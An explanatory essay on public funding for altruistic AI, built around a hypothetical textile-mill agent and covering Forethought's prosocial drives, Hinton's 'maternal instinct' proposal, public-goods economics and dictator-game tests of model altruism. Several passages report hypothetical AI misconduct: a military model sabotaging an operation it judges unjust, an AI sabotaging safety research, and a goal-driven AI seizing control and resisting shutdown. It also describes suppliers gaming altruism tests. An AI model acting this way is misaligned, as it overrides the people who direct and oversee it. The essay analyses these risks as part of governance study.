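# Public funding and governance of AI built to be altruistic

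## What public funding of altruistic AI means

Public funding of altruistic AI is government spending on AI systems disposed to act for the good of people other than their users, at some disadvantage to the user or owner. Some definitions of altruism also require caring about others for their own sake. Most AI products serve whoever operates them, within limits the developer sets for safety and legality. A publicly funded altruistic system would also give weight to the interests of neighbours, bystanders and strangers. No known government programme is called "altruistic AI". The nearest existing cases are programmes in which several governments pay for AI with values they have specified, or decline to buy AI without them.

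In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the manager of a textile mill on a river tells an AI agent to cut costs by switching off a filter on the mill's waste water. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as placing orders and changing machine settings. The filter costs €2 million a year to run, and no law requires it. Without it, a town downstream that drinks from the river would pay €1 million a year more to clean its water, and some of the river's trout would die. The order is lawful and its effect on the town is foreseeable, so what the agent does depends on its dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations.

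### How a language model gets its dispositions

The agent runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer hides words (usually the next word in today's chat models) and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Humans through Public Policy* (Nay and Daily, 2022) gives the example of a sentence with a gap before "grow on trees". After training on billions of words, some of them about horticulture, the model ranks apples, pears and oranges as likely. Nothing in pretraining favours the mill or the town. The training text contains both cost-cutting memos and campaigners' letters about dirty rivers, and a pretrained model can continue either.

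Preference training narrows the range of answers a model gives. The model produces several answers to a request, people score them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that scored higher. If the scorers keep preferring answers that mention the town, the model will tend to mention it, and perhaps also to mention tenants or patients in tasks unrelated to rivers.

Scoring answers by hand gets slow and expensive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in 2023 that paid workers struggle to keep up as answers grow more numerous and complex. Its method, Constitutional AI, uses a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers against a written charter. The company's current charter, *Claude's Constitution*, contains some rules but consists largely of reasons, because the company believes that teaching a model a narrow behavior can also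 change how it behaves in other situations. For example, a model that has learned always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, may pick up a general habit of protecting itself from blame.

That spreading is also why a funder cannot be sure of getting the disposition it pays for. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes a charter called the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several ways in which training can fail to produce the intended behavior. One is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that scored well by writing sympathetic paragraphs about affected towns might write such a paragraph at the mill and still switch off the filter.

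Developers can also change a model's behaviour after training by giving it standing instructions that it receives before the user's. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an essay from a research group that studies the social effects of advanced AI, counts these instructions as part of a system's character, along with any screening of its output. Funding a well-disposed model would therefore not let a government determine the dispositions of every product that runs on it.

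### Three agents at the mill

An obedient agent switches off the filter and reports saving €2 million. It might mention the town if the manager seemed likely to care.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic aims at pure obedience, but OpenAI has stayed closer to it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model was to obey users and the businesses that build on it except in specified categories. The rules that nobody could override mostly concerned catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law, none of which covers making a water supply more expensive. In OpenAI's own example, a model asked to help start a tobacco business should write the business plan, and it violates the Spec if it opens with ethical questions instead. OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

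OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, which makes the mill a harder case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that understand human values as well as instructions, and that can use judgement where the instructions give no guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The townspeople are plainly among those affected. But the Spec's foundation is still faithfulness to human intent, and the manager's intent is also plain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. An agent that followed the new Spec would probably warn the manager and then obey.

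A harm-avoiding agent refuses to do the damage itself. It leaves the filter on, tells the manager why, and gets on with other work. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. The comparison does not quite fit the mill, because turning off the filter would violate no code. But Anthropic also wants Claude to take care over actions that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties, and turning off the filter is such an action.

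But taking care doesn't always mean refusing. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how probable and severe a harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, and whether Claude is its direct cause. Here the harm is nearly certain, affects a whole town, and would be caused directly by the agent. But the saving is twice the loss, and the manager could switch the filter back on next week. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the agent should switch it off. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for steps that nobody requested, so the case for leaving the filter on would be stronger if the manager had said only "cut costs" and the agent had thought of switching it off by itself.

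An agent built only to avoid harm is responsible only for its own acts. Anthropic openly accepts this for Claude's most serious prohibitions, which forbid it to assist a bioweapons attack but do not require it to prevent one. The charter as a whole leaves Claude room to do somewhat more. If a second mill upstream were already polluting the town's water, an agent built only to avoid harm could notice this in the river data and carry on with its work.

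An altruistic agent would tell someone. It would also look for a better answer to the original order and propose it unasked. The mill could switch off the filter, pay the town its €1 million, and keep the other €1 million, which is half the saving the law allowed it. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* calls this disposition a "proactive prosocial drive". It involves more than refusing, and it benefits people other than the user, even if that makes the AI slightly less helpful to the user. One of Forethought's human examples is a city planner who, unprompted, warns of the flood risk of a new housing development and suggests better drainage. At least in Forethought's version, the altruistic agent would not secretly leave the filter running, because prohibitions on deception and sabotage rank above any prosocial drive. If the manager refused to pay the town,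 the agent would have to decide whether to carry out the original order, as the harm-avoiding agent did.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of harm to anyone else. An obedient agent fully meets this standard, which is close to what other writers call alignment with intent. A system is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Social alignment is a form of value alignment in which the values are society's rather than a philosopher's or a company's.

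Direct alignment can fail at three points: the operator may not know what she wants, she may fail to convey it, or the system may carry it out wrongly. If the agent misread the order and shut down the mill's fire sprinklers, that would be a direct failure, and the manager would pay to have it fixed. She has no such reason to fix the filter problem, because the town bears the cost. That cost is an externality, meaning it falls on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer who tunes a social network to hold its users' attention, learns that it is increasing political polarisation, and leaves it unchanged. Better engineering would not solve this kind of problem, because the operator lacks a motive to fix it. Social norms, laws, taxes or subsidies have to supply one.

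Social alignment means that harms and benefits to outsiders count, in the balance that society would choose. It allows some harm: companies take customers from each other every day, and society approves. But society often has not chosen a balance. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no method of combining individual preferences can guarantee a complete and consistent social ranking unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. For example, nearly everyone might prefer compensating the town to either leaving it with the bill or closing the mill, but disagree about which of those two is worse. A socially aligned agent must then choose compensation when it can. If compensation is impossible, the ranking does not determine which of the other two it should choose.

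Whether a system is socially aligned also depends on the size of the group. Korinek and Balwit note that a system can be socially aligned within a corporation if it serves the workers, shareholders and suppliers together. Switching off the filter may suit all of them, but the same system is misaligned once the group includes the people in the river valley.

### Whose welfare, and whose judgement

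A public funder has to decide whose welfare the system takes into account and, separately, who judges what is good for them. The phrase "society's values" conflates these two questions.

An altruistic agent's scope is the set of beings whose welfare it counts. At the mill, the agent might count only the manager and the town, or it might also count people not yet born, or the trout. Anthropic includes the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the things Claude should weigh. For an agent with that scope, a payment of €1 million to the town does not settle the matter, because the money does not help the trout.

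Even when people agree on whose interests an agent should count, someone still has to choose how it weighs them. Suppose an agent counts only the people of the mill and the town, and compensation is impossible. Under a rule that adds up everybody's money, it would switch the filter off, because €2 million exceeds €1 million. Under a rule that puts the worst-off person first, which economists call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, it would leave the filter on if the poorest people involved were townspeople with a water bill.

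An AI can be built to consider everyone's interests even if only a few people decide what that requires. Anthropic's charter extends to all sentient beings, and one employee, Amanda Askell, wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Conversely, a town could hold a fair vote and choose an agent that protects the town by sending waste to the next one. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the social alignment problem in theory, but that an altruist who misread society's preferences, or failed to notice them changing, "would become a dictator". They consider this risk significant wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake.

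OpenAI defends obedience out of a similar worry. It argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. This is a good argument against letting a company make those judgments, but it doesn't show that nobody should make them. An obedient model still leaves them to someone, and in the mill example the manager decides how much the town's water matters.

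Nay and Daily propose law as another source for the judgement. They argue that democratic policy-making already combines citizens' values into rules, so developers should train models on the output of legislatures and regulators. They concede that many important values never get into public policy. The filter is an example, since an agent guided only by statute would find no objection to switching it off. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, turn to moral philosophy and derive five values from the conditions of human existence: survival, the continuation of the species across generations, society, education and truth. These are hard to reject but, as Hou and Green acknowledge, too abstract to mark a model's answer against, and someone still has to translate "survival" into a view on waste water. Forethought raises a third possibility, "compromise alignment",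 in which developers look for behaviour that a broad coalition of powerful groups can accept, though that coalition may not include a small town.

Funders who pay only for technical work still face the choice of which values an AI should have. Hou and Green, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguish the technical problem of encoding values in a system from the normative problem of deciding which values to encode. They observe that nobody can use a training method without first getting values from somewhere.

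### Four routes for public money

The town's obvious remedy is a law requiring filters, which would bind the manager and, through her, the agent. Korinek and Balwit argue that society should increasingly impose norms on AI systems directly as well, because operators sometimes break the rules and well-meaning operators sometimes fail to get their systems to do what they intend. Public money is one way to build norms into the systems themselves. It can take four routes, which differ in who does the judging and in whether the result is used at the mill.

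A research grant pays for knowledge. For example, a funding agency might pay a university to work out how to train a mill's AI agent to notice effects on the nearby town. The researchers would publish a method or a test, which the mill could ignore. Applicants frame the problem and expert reviewers usually choose among the applications, so specialists do most of the judging. Britain and the European Union both fund research that bears on AI values.

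Under a contract for a working system, a ministry specifies what the agent must do and whose values it must follow, then pays a supplier to deliver it. The ministry can demand more than a grant-giver can, but the system serves the ministry's own purposes, which may not include helping towns or rivers. The closest example is an American military programme that aims to align AI with chosen experts.

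Public institutions can also build a model themselves, as Swiss institutions have done. They then control the training data, the preference training and the charter, and can develop the model entirely in the open if they wish. The difficulty is adoption, because even a public model with an admirable charter does not help people affected by an organization that uses a commercial model instead.

A procurement condition costs the least, because the government pays for no training. It announces that it will buy only AI that meets a stated requirement, and developers who want its business adjust their products. The United States has used purchasing rules in this way. Officials decide what to require, and their judgement may change with the next government. The requirement also affects the AI a developer sells to other customers, unless the developer makes a separate version for the government.

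A government could attach further terms to any of these routes. It could leave the choice of values to a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who study an issue and make proposals. It could also require an AI impact assessment, a term Korinek and Balwit use for a review modelled on the environmental assessments that precede a new highway or airport. They suggest making these assessments compulsory for government-funded AI projects. If the mill's agent had been one of those projects, the assessment would have recorded the town's €1 million before anyone gave the order.

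## The proposal for prosocial AI and the argument for paying with public money

Most people who want AI to act for the good of outsiders have made their case to AI companies. The argument for public money needs a further step from ordinary public economics.

### Forethought's good citizen

Forethought bases its "proactive prosocial drives" on people who do a little more than their job requires. For example, a lorry driver stops at a crash although it will delay him, and a delivery driver knocks on the door of an elderly resident who hasn't collected her post for days. A government contractor might point out that a design could endanger the public, or a financial adviser might mention that a client could leave money to charity and explain the tax consequences.

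None of these people spends the whole day looking for good to do, and Forethought doesn't want AI to do so either. AI would help now and then in the course of other work. These acts would matter because there would be many of them, some in influential roles, since AI systems may come to run research organisations, advise politicians and design institutions. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) imagine a doomsday cult member who orders DNA samples and laboratory equipment from several suppliers. An AI that manages logistics for a multinational company notices that the suspicious orders are all going to one address. If its developer trained it just to do its job, it does nothing, but if it was trained to be a good citizen, it contacts the authorities even though the company earns nothing from the call.

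Forethought prefers to give the AI virtues such as integrity and civic-mindedness, rules such as "proactively flag large risks", and simple habits, rather than one overall goal such as benefiting humanity. It worries that an AI with one overall goal might seek power, because almost any large goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and fewer people able to interfere. This argument is known as instrumental convergence. For example, an AI whose goal was clean rivers would have a reason to get control of the mills and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. At the textile mill, an agent with the rule about flagging risks would tell the manager about the town's water and then have nothing left to pursue.

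Forethought also wants the drives to depend on context. For example, a habit of warning people when the stakes are high can stay inactive while the agent files invoices. Copies of a model working in different contexts would then have different drives at any given moment, so they would be less likely to collude than copies that all share a single overall goal.

Forethought doubts that a bundle of habits would conflict and achieve little, partly because human cultures have tended to settle on moralities closer to virtues than to calculating consequences, which often backfires. People and separate AI systems can still calculate which habits would do the most good, and developers can train those habits into the models they release and revise them as the world changes. In situations nobody foresaw, the right habit may not activate, and an AI that cared about the outcome itself might do better.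 Forethought thinks this drawback may be worth accepting.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts". In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) reported his argument that any smart AI agent will quickly develop the aims of staying alive and getting more control, so people should stop trying to dominate it. The only case Hinton knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

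In November 2025, an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, and he answered "Not really" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). In 2026, he told a Toronto audience that AIs must care more about people than about themselves, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

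At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton discussed whether such an instinct would last in a superintelligent AI that might be able to rewrite its own code. He compared the AI to a mother whose baby is crying. She may long for sleep, but she doesn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton wants developers to build AI that would keep its caring instinct for the same reason. He also said, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), that the big technology companies concentrate too much on winning the race for more intelligent systems.

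Hinton and Forethought propose nearly opposite designs. Hinton's model is a mother's instinct, which is always active and can outrank her other wishes, whereas Forethought's drives are occasional and rank below honesty and human control. A public agency that invited proposals for "caring AI" would receive both kinds and have to choose between them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, favoured a third design. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he would build systems that can act only to achieve set goals, within hard-coded guardrails. His examples of guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans, though Hinton thinks subservience will not last.

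### Positive alignment

In May 2026 a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) that alignment research has concentrated too much on preventing harm. They compare the field to psychology in the decades when it studied illness and neglected well-being. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or leave them dependent on it. The group wants AI that stays safe and actively supports the flourishing of people and ecosystems. Users and communities would choose their own idea of flourishing, and many institutions would share oversight.

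This overlaps only partly with altruism, because much of the benefit would go to the user. For example, a tutor that makes a student work out the answer helps the student. But Laukkonen and colleagues also want systems to take account of families, wider society and animals, which may leave the user worse off. Buyers might pay for the part that helps them, but even that is uncertain, since the group points out that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding.

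### Who asks governments to pay

Forethought asks companies to train prosocial drives and to be open about them. Neither Forethought nor Laukkonen and colleagues ask for public money. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that governments could set broad outcomes and license private regulators to check whether AI systems meet them. They argue that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. A ministry that wanted to fund one official model of altruism would have to answer that objection.

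Hinton does want governments to do some of the work. In July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. According to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), he reasoned that countries may be reluctant to share what makes AI more intelligent but should be willing to share methods of making it benevolent, because no country wants AI to take over.

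On the same visit Hinton signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by more than 20 AI experts. One of its proposals, as reported on the Chinese portal NetEase, is that governments and companies invest in developing safe AI. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an earlier statement published by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. It asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The scientists' definition of safety included alignment with "appropriate norms and values", along with reliability and human control. These requests cover safe or beneficial AI in general, and a budget for altruism would be a small part of them.

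### Benefits that no buyer pays for

In an invented example, ten million people in a country each use an AI agent with a prosocial default. The default costs each user €2 a year in small delays and unwanted warnings. Each agent brings other people €5 a year of benefit, spread evenly over the ten million. Together, the users lose €20 million and gain €50 million, so the country is €30 million a year better off, or €3 per user.

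A user who switches to an obedient agent saves €2. She gives up almost nothing, because her own agent's €5 went to everyone else, and she still receives the benefits from other people's agents. Everyone has the same incentive, so if they choose separately they all switch, and each ends up €3 a year worse off than under the default. The benefit to non-users is an external effect, like the mill's pollution, but positive.

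Forethought comes close to this point when it suggests asking all users how they would want models to behave in every situation, including when other people are using them. In the example, the ten million would choose the prosocial default if asked that question, but would reject it if a salesman asked each of them what she wanted from her own agent.

So far the example assumes that developers know how to build such a default, but for the most ambitious versions they do not. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) calls Hinton's proposal theoretical and notes that researchers have no reliable method of ensuring that a superintelligent system would consistently put human safety first. Somebody has to pay to find the methods, and this leads to a different market failure. A published method is what economists call a public good, because one company's use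 of it leaves just as much for the others and the discoverer cannot easily stop anyone from using it. A company could keep its method secret, but then its rivals would have to pay to rediscover it, and the company would still be selling a product whose extra benefits go mostly to people who are not its customers.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should pay for. With a private good such as bread, each buyer compares the price of another loaf with her own benefit from it. With a public good everyone benefits from the same unit at once, so the benefits have to be added together. Spending should rise until the sum of everyone's benefit from a little more equals the cost of providing it:

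MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the most the first person would pay for a little more research, MB₂ is the most the second person would pay, and so on for all n people. MC is the cost of that extra research. In the example, the first €10 million of research finds a method that produces the default described above. Later rounds improve the method, so the agents notice more and pester their users less. The table includes only one year of benefits to keep the sums simple.

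| Round of research | Cost | Gain per person | Gain to ten million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €10 million | €3.00 | €30 million |
| Second | €10 million | €1.80 | €18 million |
| Third | €10 million | €1.00 | €10 million |
| Fourth | €10 million | €0.40 | €4 million |

The government should pay for three rounds, because the third just covers its cost and the fourth does not. No individual would pay for even the first, which is worth €3 to her and costs €10 million.

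The weak point is the €5 benefit to others. A funder could estimate the €2 from what users pay to avoid interruptions, but the benefit to others is much harder to estimate. Much of it may come from rare events like the cult's parcels, where one phone call might save thousands of lives or turn out to be a false alarm about a school laboratory. If the true figure were €1, the default would leave the country €10 million a year worse off, and the research would be wasted.

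The sum should also include people in other countries. A method published in one country works in all the others, so a government that counts only its own residents will spend too little or wait for another country to pay. Hinton's point about shared interests explains why countries would publish a method once they had it, but not who would pay to find it.

### A law or a tax instead

Governments can also change incentives directly. If the mill had to pay the town €1 million for every year the filter was off, even a perfectly obedient agent would take the town's loss into account, because it would be a cost to the manager. Among the ten million users, a tax of €3 a year on obedient agents would keep everyone on the prosocial default, because switching would save only €2. A mandate might be even simpler. For example, a city could require an AI check of flood risk for every housing plan, which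 is more dependable than hoping the planner's assistant will mention it.

These tools are probably better than paying for altruistic AI when officials can name a harm in advance and measure it, and they cost the treasury less. Altruistic dispositions are useful against harms that no rule covers. Officials could have written a rule to catch the cult's orders only if they had anticipated that combination of goods arriving at one address from separate suppliers.

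A legislature could try to require the disposition itself, with a law that AI agents must warn of serious harm to others. Such a law would depend on the research, because developers would need to know how to train the disposition and regulators how to test for it. The research may also need the law, because a free method saves developers the cost of inventing one but doesn't remove the €2 that each user saves by switching to an obedient agent.

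### Whether companies would adopt the methods

Funded research changes nothing if the leading companies ignore it. In the example, if only half of all agents use the method, every gain in the table halves. The first round of research is still worth funding, since it brings €15 million of benefit and costs €10 million, but the second is not. If fewer than a third of agents use the method, no round is worth funding. Early adopters' users also lose out when fewer than 40% of agents have the default, because each user gets back less than the €2 she gives up.

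MacAskill and Davidson treat competition as the main objection to any work on AI character. The pursuit of profit, public approval and military power may push developers to build AI that helps with almost anything, or products that each customer can adjust. A determined user can also get round a model's character by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces or by retraining the model.

In one of their scenarios, the armed forces widely use a model with an exemplary character. The model concludes that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the developer of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's purely obedient model replaces it. In the happier version, the model also follows clear rules about military work and helps with the operation. Its developers wrote those rules with input from both political parties and tested them in public.

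They reply that competition leaves developers some room to choose how their AI behaves. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already behave differently, and companies with very different cultures succeed. Because constitutional crises are rare, the market puts little pressure on how an AI behaves in one, so a developer can improve that behaviour with almost no loss of sales. Users might be mildly annoyed when an AI encourages them to reflect on their values, but not enough to leave. Early choices may also last, because they shape what users expect. People used to AI with ethical commitments may be horrified by a model without any, and people used to a pure instrument may expect every model to be one.

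These replies are strongest for drives that cost the user almost nothing, closer to two cents than to €2, and a sensible funder would begin with those. The argument about early choices is also a reason to pay soon, before expectations become fixed. But MacAskill and Davidson are reasoning about how markets could behave, and a funder would want to see what users do when they can easily switch to an obedient alternative. Government purchasing could help a little by giving the methods at least one large customer. The opposite risk is that a grant pays for work companies would have done anyway. Anthropic's charter already gives Claude some room to act for society's benefit, without a public subsidy.

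### The risk of a takeover

Besides avoiding a single overall goal, Forethought suggests several precautions against an altruistic AI seizing power to do good. Developers can rank the AI's prosocial drives below obeying the law and accepting human control. They can train these drives less on long tasks than they train helpfulness, so that the drives are less likely to motivate a long plan. Or they can leave the drives out of training and put them in the model's standing instructions, so that the model helps strangers because it is following instructions. Instructions alone may produce a crude version of the drives, so a compromise is to train the drives on many examples but have them appear only when an instruction calls for them.

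Forethought admits that most of these precautions also reduce the good that the drives can do, and it does not say exactly how much of that good to give up for safety. It also concedes that altruism makes misbehaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a company catches its AI sabotaging a piece of safety research. In an obedient model, that would be clear evidence of a dangerous fault, but an altruistic model might have done it because it believed the research would help someone build AI with secret loyalties. If sabotage is flatly prohibited, the act is a failure either way, but investigators would still not know whether the AI was seeking power or misguidedly trying to do good.

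The danger is greatest in the AI systems that companies use internally, because those systems help build and test their successors. Forethought suggests keeping some of these systems purely obedient and putting the drives in the products everyone else uses. A company that cannot maintain two characters could start with obedient AI and add the drives once the risk has fallen, though Forethought is not convinced that the delay is worthwhile.

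Forethought also suspects that pure obedience is dangerous in its own way. Models seem to take on characters from the text they learned from, and a character who does as he is told with no thought for anyone else is something like a sociopath. Such an AI might decide that it had no reason to leave humans in charge. This is more a guess about training than a finding, and Forethought is unsure how much weight to give it. The whole defence assumes that developers can train narrow drives that stay narrow, which only tests in unfamiliar situations can establish.

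### Whether any drive is uncontroversial

Forethought would limit the drives to uncontroversial ones. For example, an AI should not look for opportunities to widen or restrict access to abortion, because many people would regard either as harmful. But some of Forethought's examples are disputable. In one, an engineer at a chip manufacturer proposes building governance mechanisms into the chips to help with AI safety later. Such mechanisms could let an outsider restrict what owners do with their chips, and many owners would object. Even the charitable bequest could draw objections, because it reduces what somebody inherits.

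Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that any set of values is neutral. They note that some cultures openly reject values as familiar as free thinking and physical safety, so any choice of values will seem wrong to many people. Some would conclude that the state should not choose between moral views.

Warnings are easier to defend than interventions. When an AI agent tells the mill's manager what the town will have to pay, she still makes the decision, and people who disagree about protecting rivers can agree that she should know. Many of Forethought's examples are warnings. A funder that paid only for AI with a drive to inform people would give up some of the benefits of altruism but avoid many of the disputes.

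A company could describe an AI's drive as prosocial when its real purpose was to steer public opinion on regulation. Forethought wants companies to publish the drives they give their AI so that users and regulators can catch this. A minister who pays for such drives might be tempted to do the same, so governments should also publish the drives they fund.

### Whether machines can care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects to Hinton's proposal, arguing that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, summarises this criticism and agrees that machines can at best simulate caring, which does not guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change. Boran also finds the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes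 naturally to women.

The objection combines a claim about feelings with a claim about reliability. Feelings matter if altruism means caring about others for their own sake, and on that definition Thagard may be right that no computer qualifies. They matter much less to the town below the mill, which needs clean water whatever the agent feels. Reliability matters to everyone, but experiments can test it, and biology does not settle it. Thagard has reason to be cautious about forecasts here. In 2021 he concluded that AI would probably need centuries to fill the gaps in its abilities, and in *AI Boom or Doom?* Thagard (2026) writes of that judgement, "I have never been so wrong so fast." In the book he also calls for urgent regulation to keep AI serving human needs.

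Balogh tested care as a function and made no claim about feelings. In a small simulated world, one neural network, the "mother", raises another, the "child". The child can earn reward from its own task, or it can bring water to people who ask for it and need it within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. Balogh proved that a learner rewarded only for its own task will learn in exactly the same way regardless of which outcomes hurt other people. Its designers therefore have to supply concern for others from outside, much as laws or taxes have to supply it to the mill's manager.

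If harm reduces the child's reward by a fixed amount, a large enough reward for its own task can outweigh the penalty, so Balogh used a veto instead. The child learns to score how acceptable each action is for the people affected. It may choose only among actions that score at least one half, or the best available if none does, and its own reward decides between the actions that remain. After the mother had gone, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials, some of them in a second world where the task was to avoid saying hurtful things.

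That counters the claim that care cannot persist when incentives change, but only in a world with 27 kinds of situation and a definition of harm that Balogh wrote in advance. A real funder would have to define harm for rivers, parcels and housing plans. Balogh also has no general proof that the child would choose to keep the veto if it could remove it, and that choice is the part of Hinton's proposal that matters most for a superintelligence.

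Other critics worry about how a caring machine would affect the people it cared for. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, rejected the image of AI as a mother and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) treats care as a set of skills that people keep only by practising them, such as making commitments without guarantees and holding one another to account. An AI that anticipated every need could leave people out of practice. On this view, it would be better for the agent at the mill to tell the manager about the town than to settle the matter for her.

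## How a funder could define and test altruism in an AI system

A ministry that pays for an altruistic AI system has to be able to tell whether the supplier delivered one. Researchers have proposed four definitions precise enough to write into a contract: a weight on other people's payoffs, the range of choices a system leaves open to others, a reward for kindness, and the similarity between a system's representations of itself and of others. A system could satisfy any of them without being altruistic. Funders also use other standards, such as a charter for Switzerland's public model and the attributes of individual decision-makers for the American military programme.

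### A weight on other people's payoffs

Economists often describe altruism with a formula:

U = own payoff + α × others' payoff

U is what the decision-maker tries to maximise, and α (alpha) is the weight it gives to others. A selfish agent has an α of 0, and an agent that values a stranger's euro as much as its own has an α of 1. An AI system usually has no money, so its "own" payoff has to be the payoff of the person it works for. At the mill, the manager's gain is twice the town's loss, so when compensation is impossible, the agent will leave the filter on only if its α is above 2.

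Researchers usually measure generosity with the dictator game. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who cannot refuse or retaliate. As *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains, the player therefore has no strategic reason to give. A selfish player would give nothing, but people give about 28% of the money on average.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, divide 100 units. It gave away 46.4% on average, compared with 49.1% when the prompt told it to be generous and 22.1% when the prompt told it to be selfish. Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that language models simulate altruism in some social experiments of this kind, according to Lifeboat's *Social experiments assess ‘artificial’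 altruism displayed by large language models* (2025). "Simulate" is apt because the shares the model gave away do not measure α.

To see why, suppose the player gives away g units and the stranger receives m units for each one. Then

U = (100 − g) + α × m × g

Each unit given costs the player 1 and adds α × m. The player should therefore give everything if α × m is above 1, and nothing if it is below 1. In the ordinary game m is 1, so the formula predicts all or nothing, unless α is exactly 1, when every split is equally good. A model that gives away nearly half is doing something else, probably following a rule about equal shares. To find α, a funder would have to vary m and find the value at which the system starts to give. For example, a system that keeps everything when the stranger would get 3 units for each one given, but gives when the stranger would get 5, has an α between 1/5 and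 1/3.

Even then, the giving could have causes other than concern for the stranger. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that transfers may reflect fairness norms or a wish to think well of oneself. In its version of the game, with pots of $5 to $15, reasoning models tended to give more when the researchers induced sadness in them. A model may also be imitating how a decent person would answer. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o overestimate how altruistic people are in such games, so a model that merely did what it predicts people would do could give more than they do. The money is also imaginary. Economists have written about the dictator game for decades, so any large model has probably been trained on descriptions of generous play.

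Suppliers could also choose test conditions that make their models look more altruistic. *Benevolent Dictators?* reports that slight changes of wording significantly affect models' decisions. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment, and the reasoning models cooperated less. A supplier could pass the test with reasoning switched off and then sell the product with it switched on. Asking a model about its own character can't replace observing its behaviour, which is why Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, measures self-reports and altruistic behaviour separately.

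Results from other games can also be ambiguous. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) used the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Some models offered more than half, which could reflect either generosity or a strong aversion to rejection.

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the model using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning. They gave Llama pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "generous" or "selfish", and picked out the 2,048 features whose activity differed most. To test whether these features caused the giving, they ran the model on a generous prompt but gave 328 features linked to multi-step reasoning the activity recorded under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. It fell by 0.6 points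 when they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the set.

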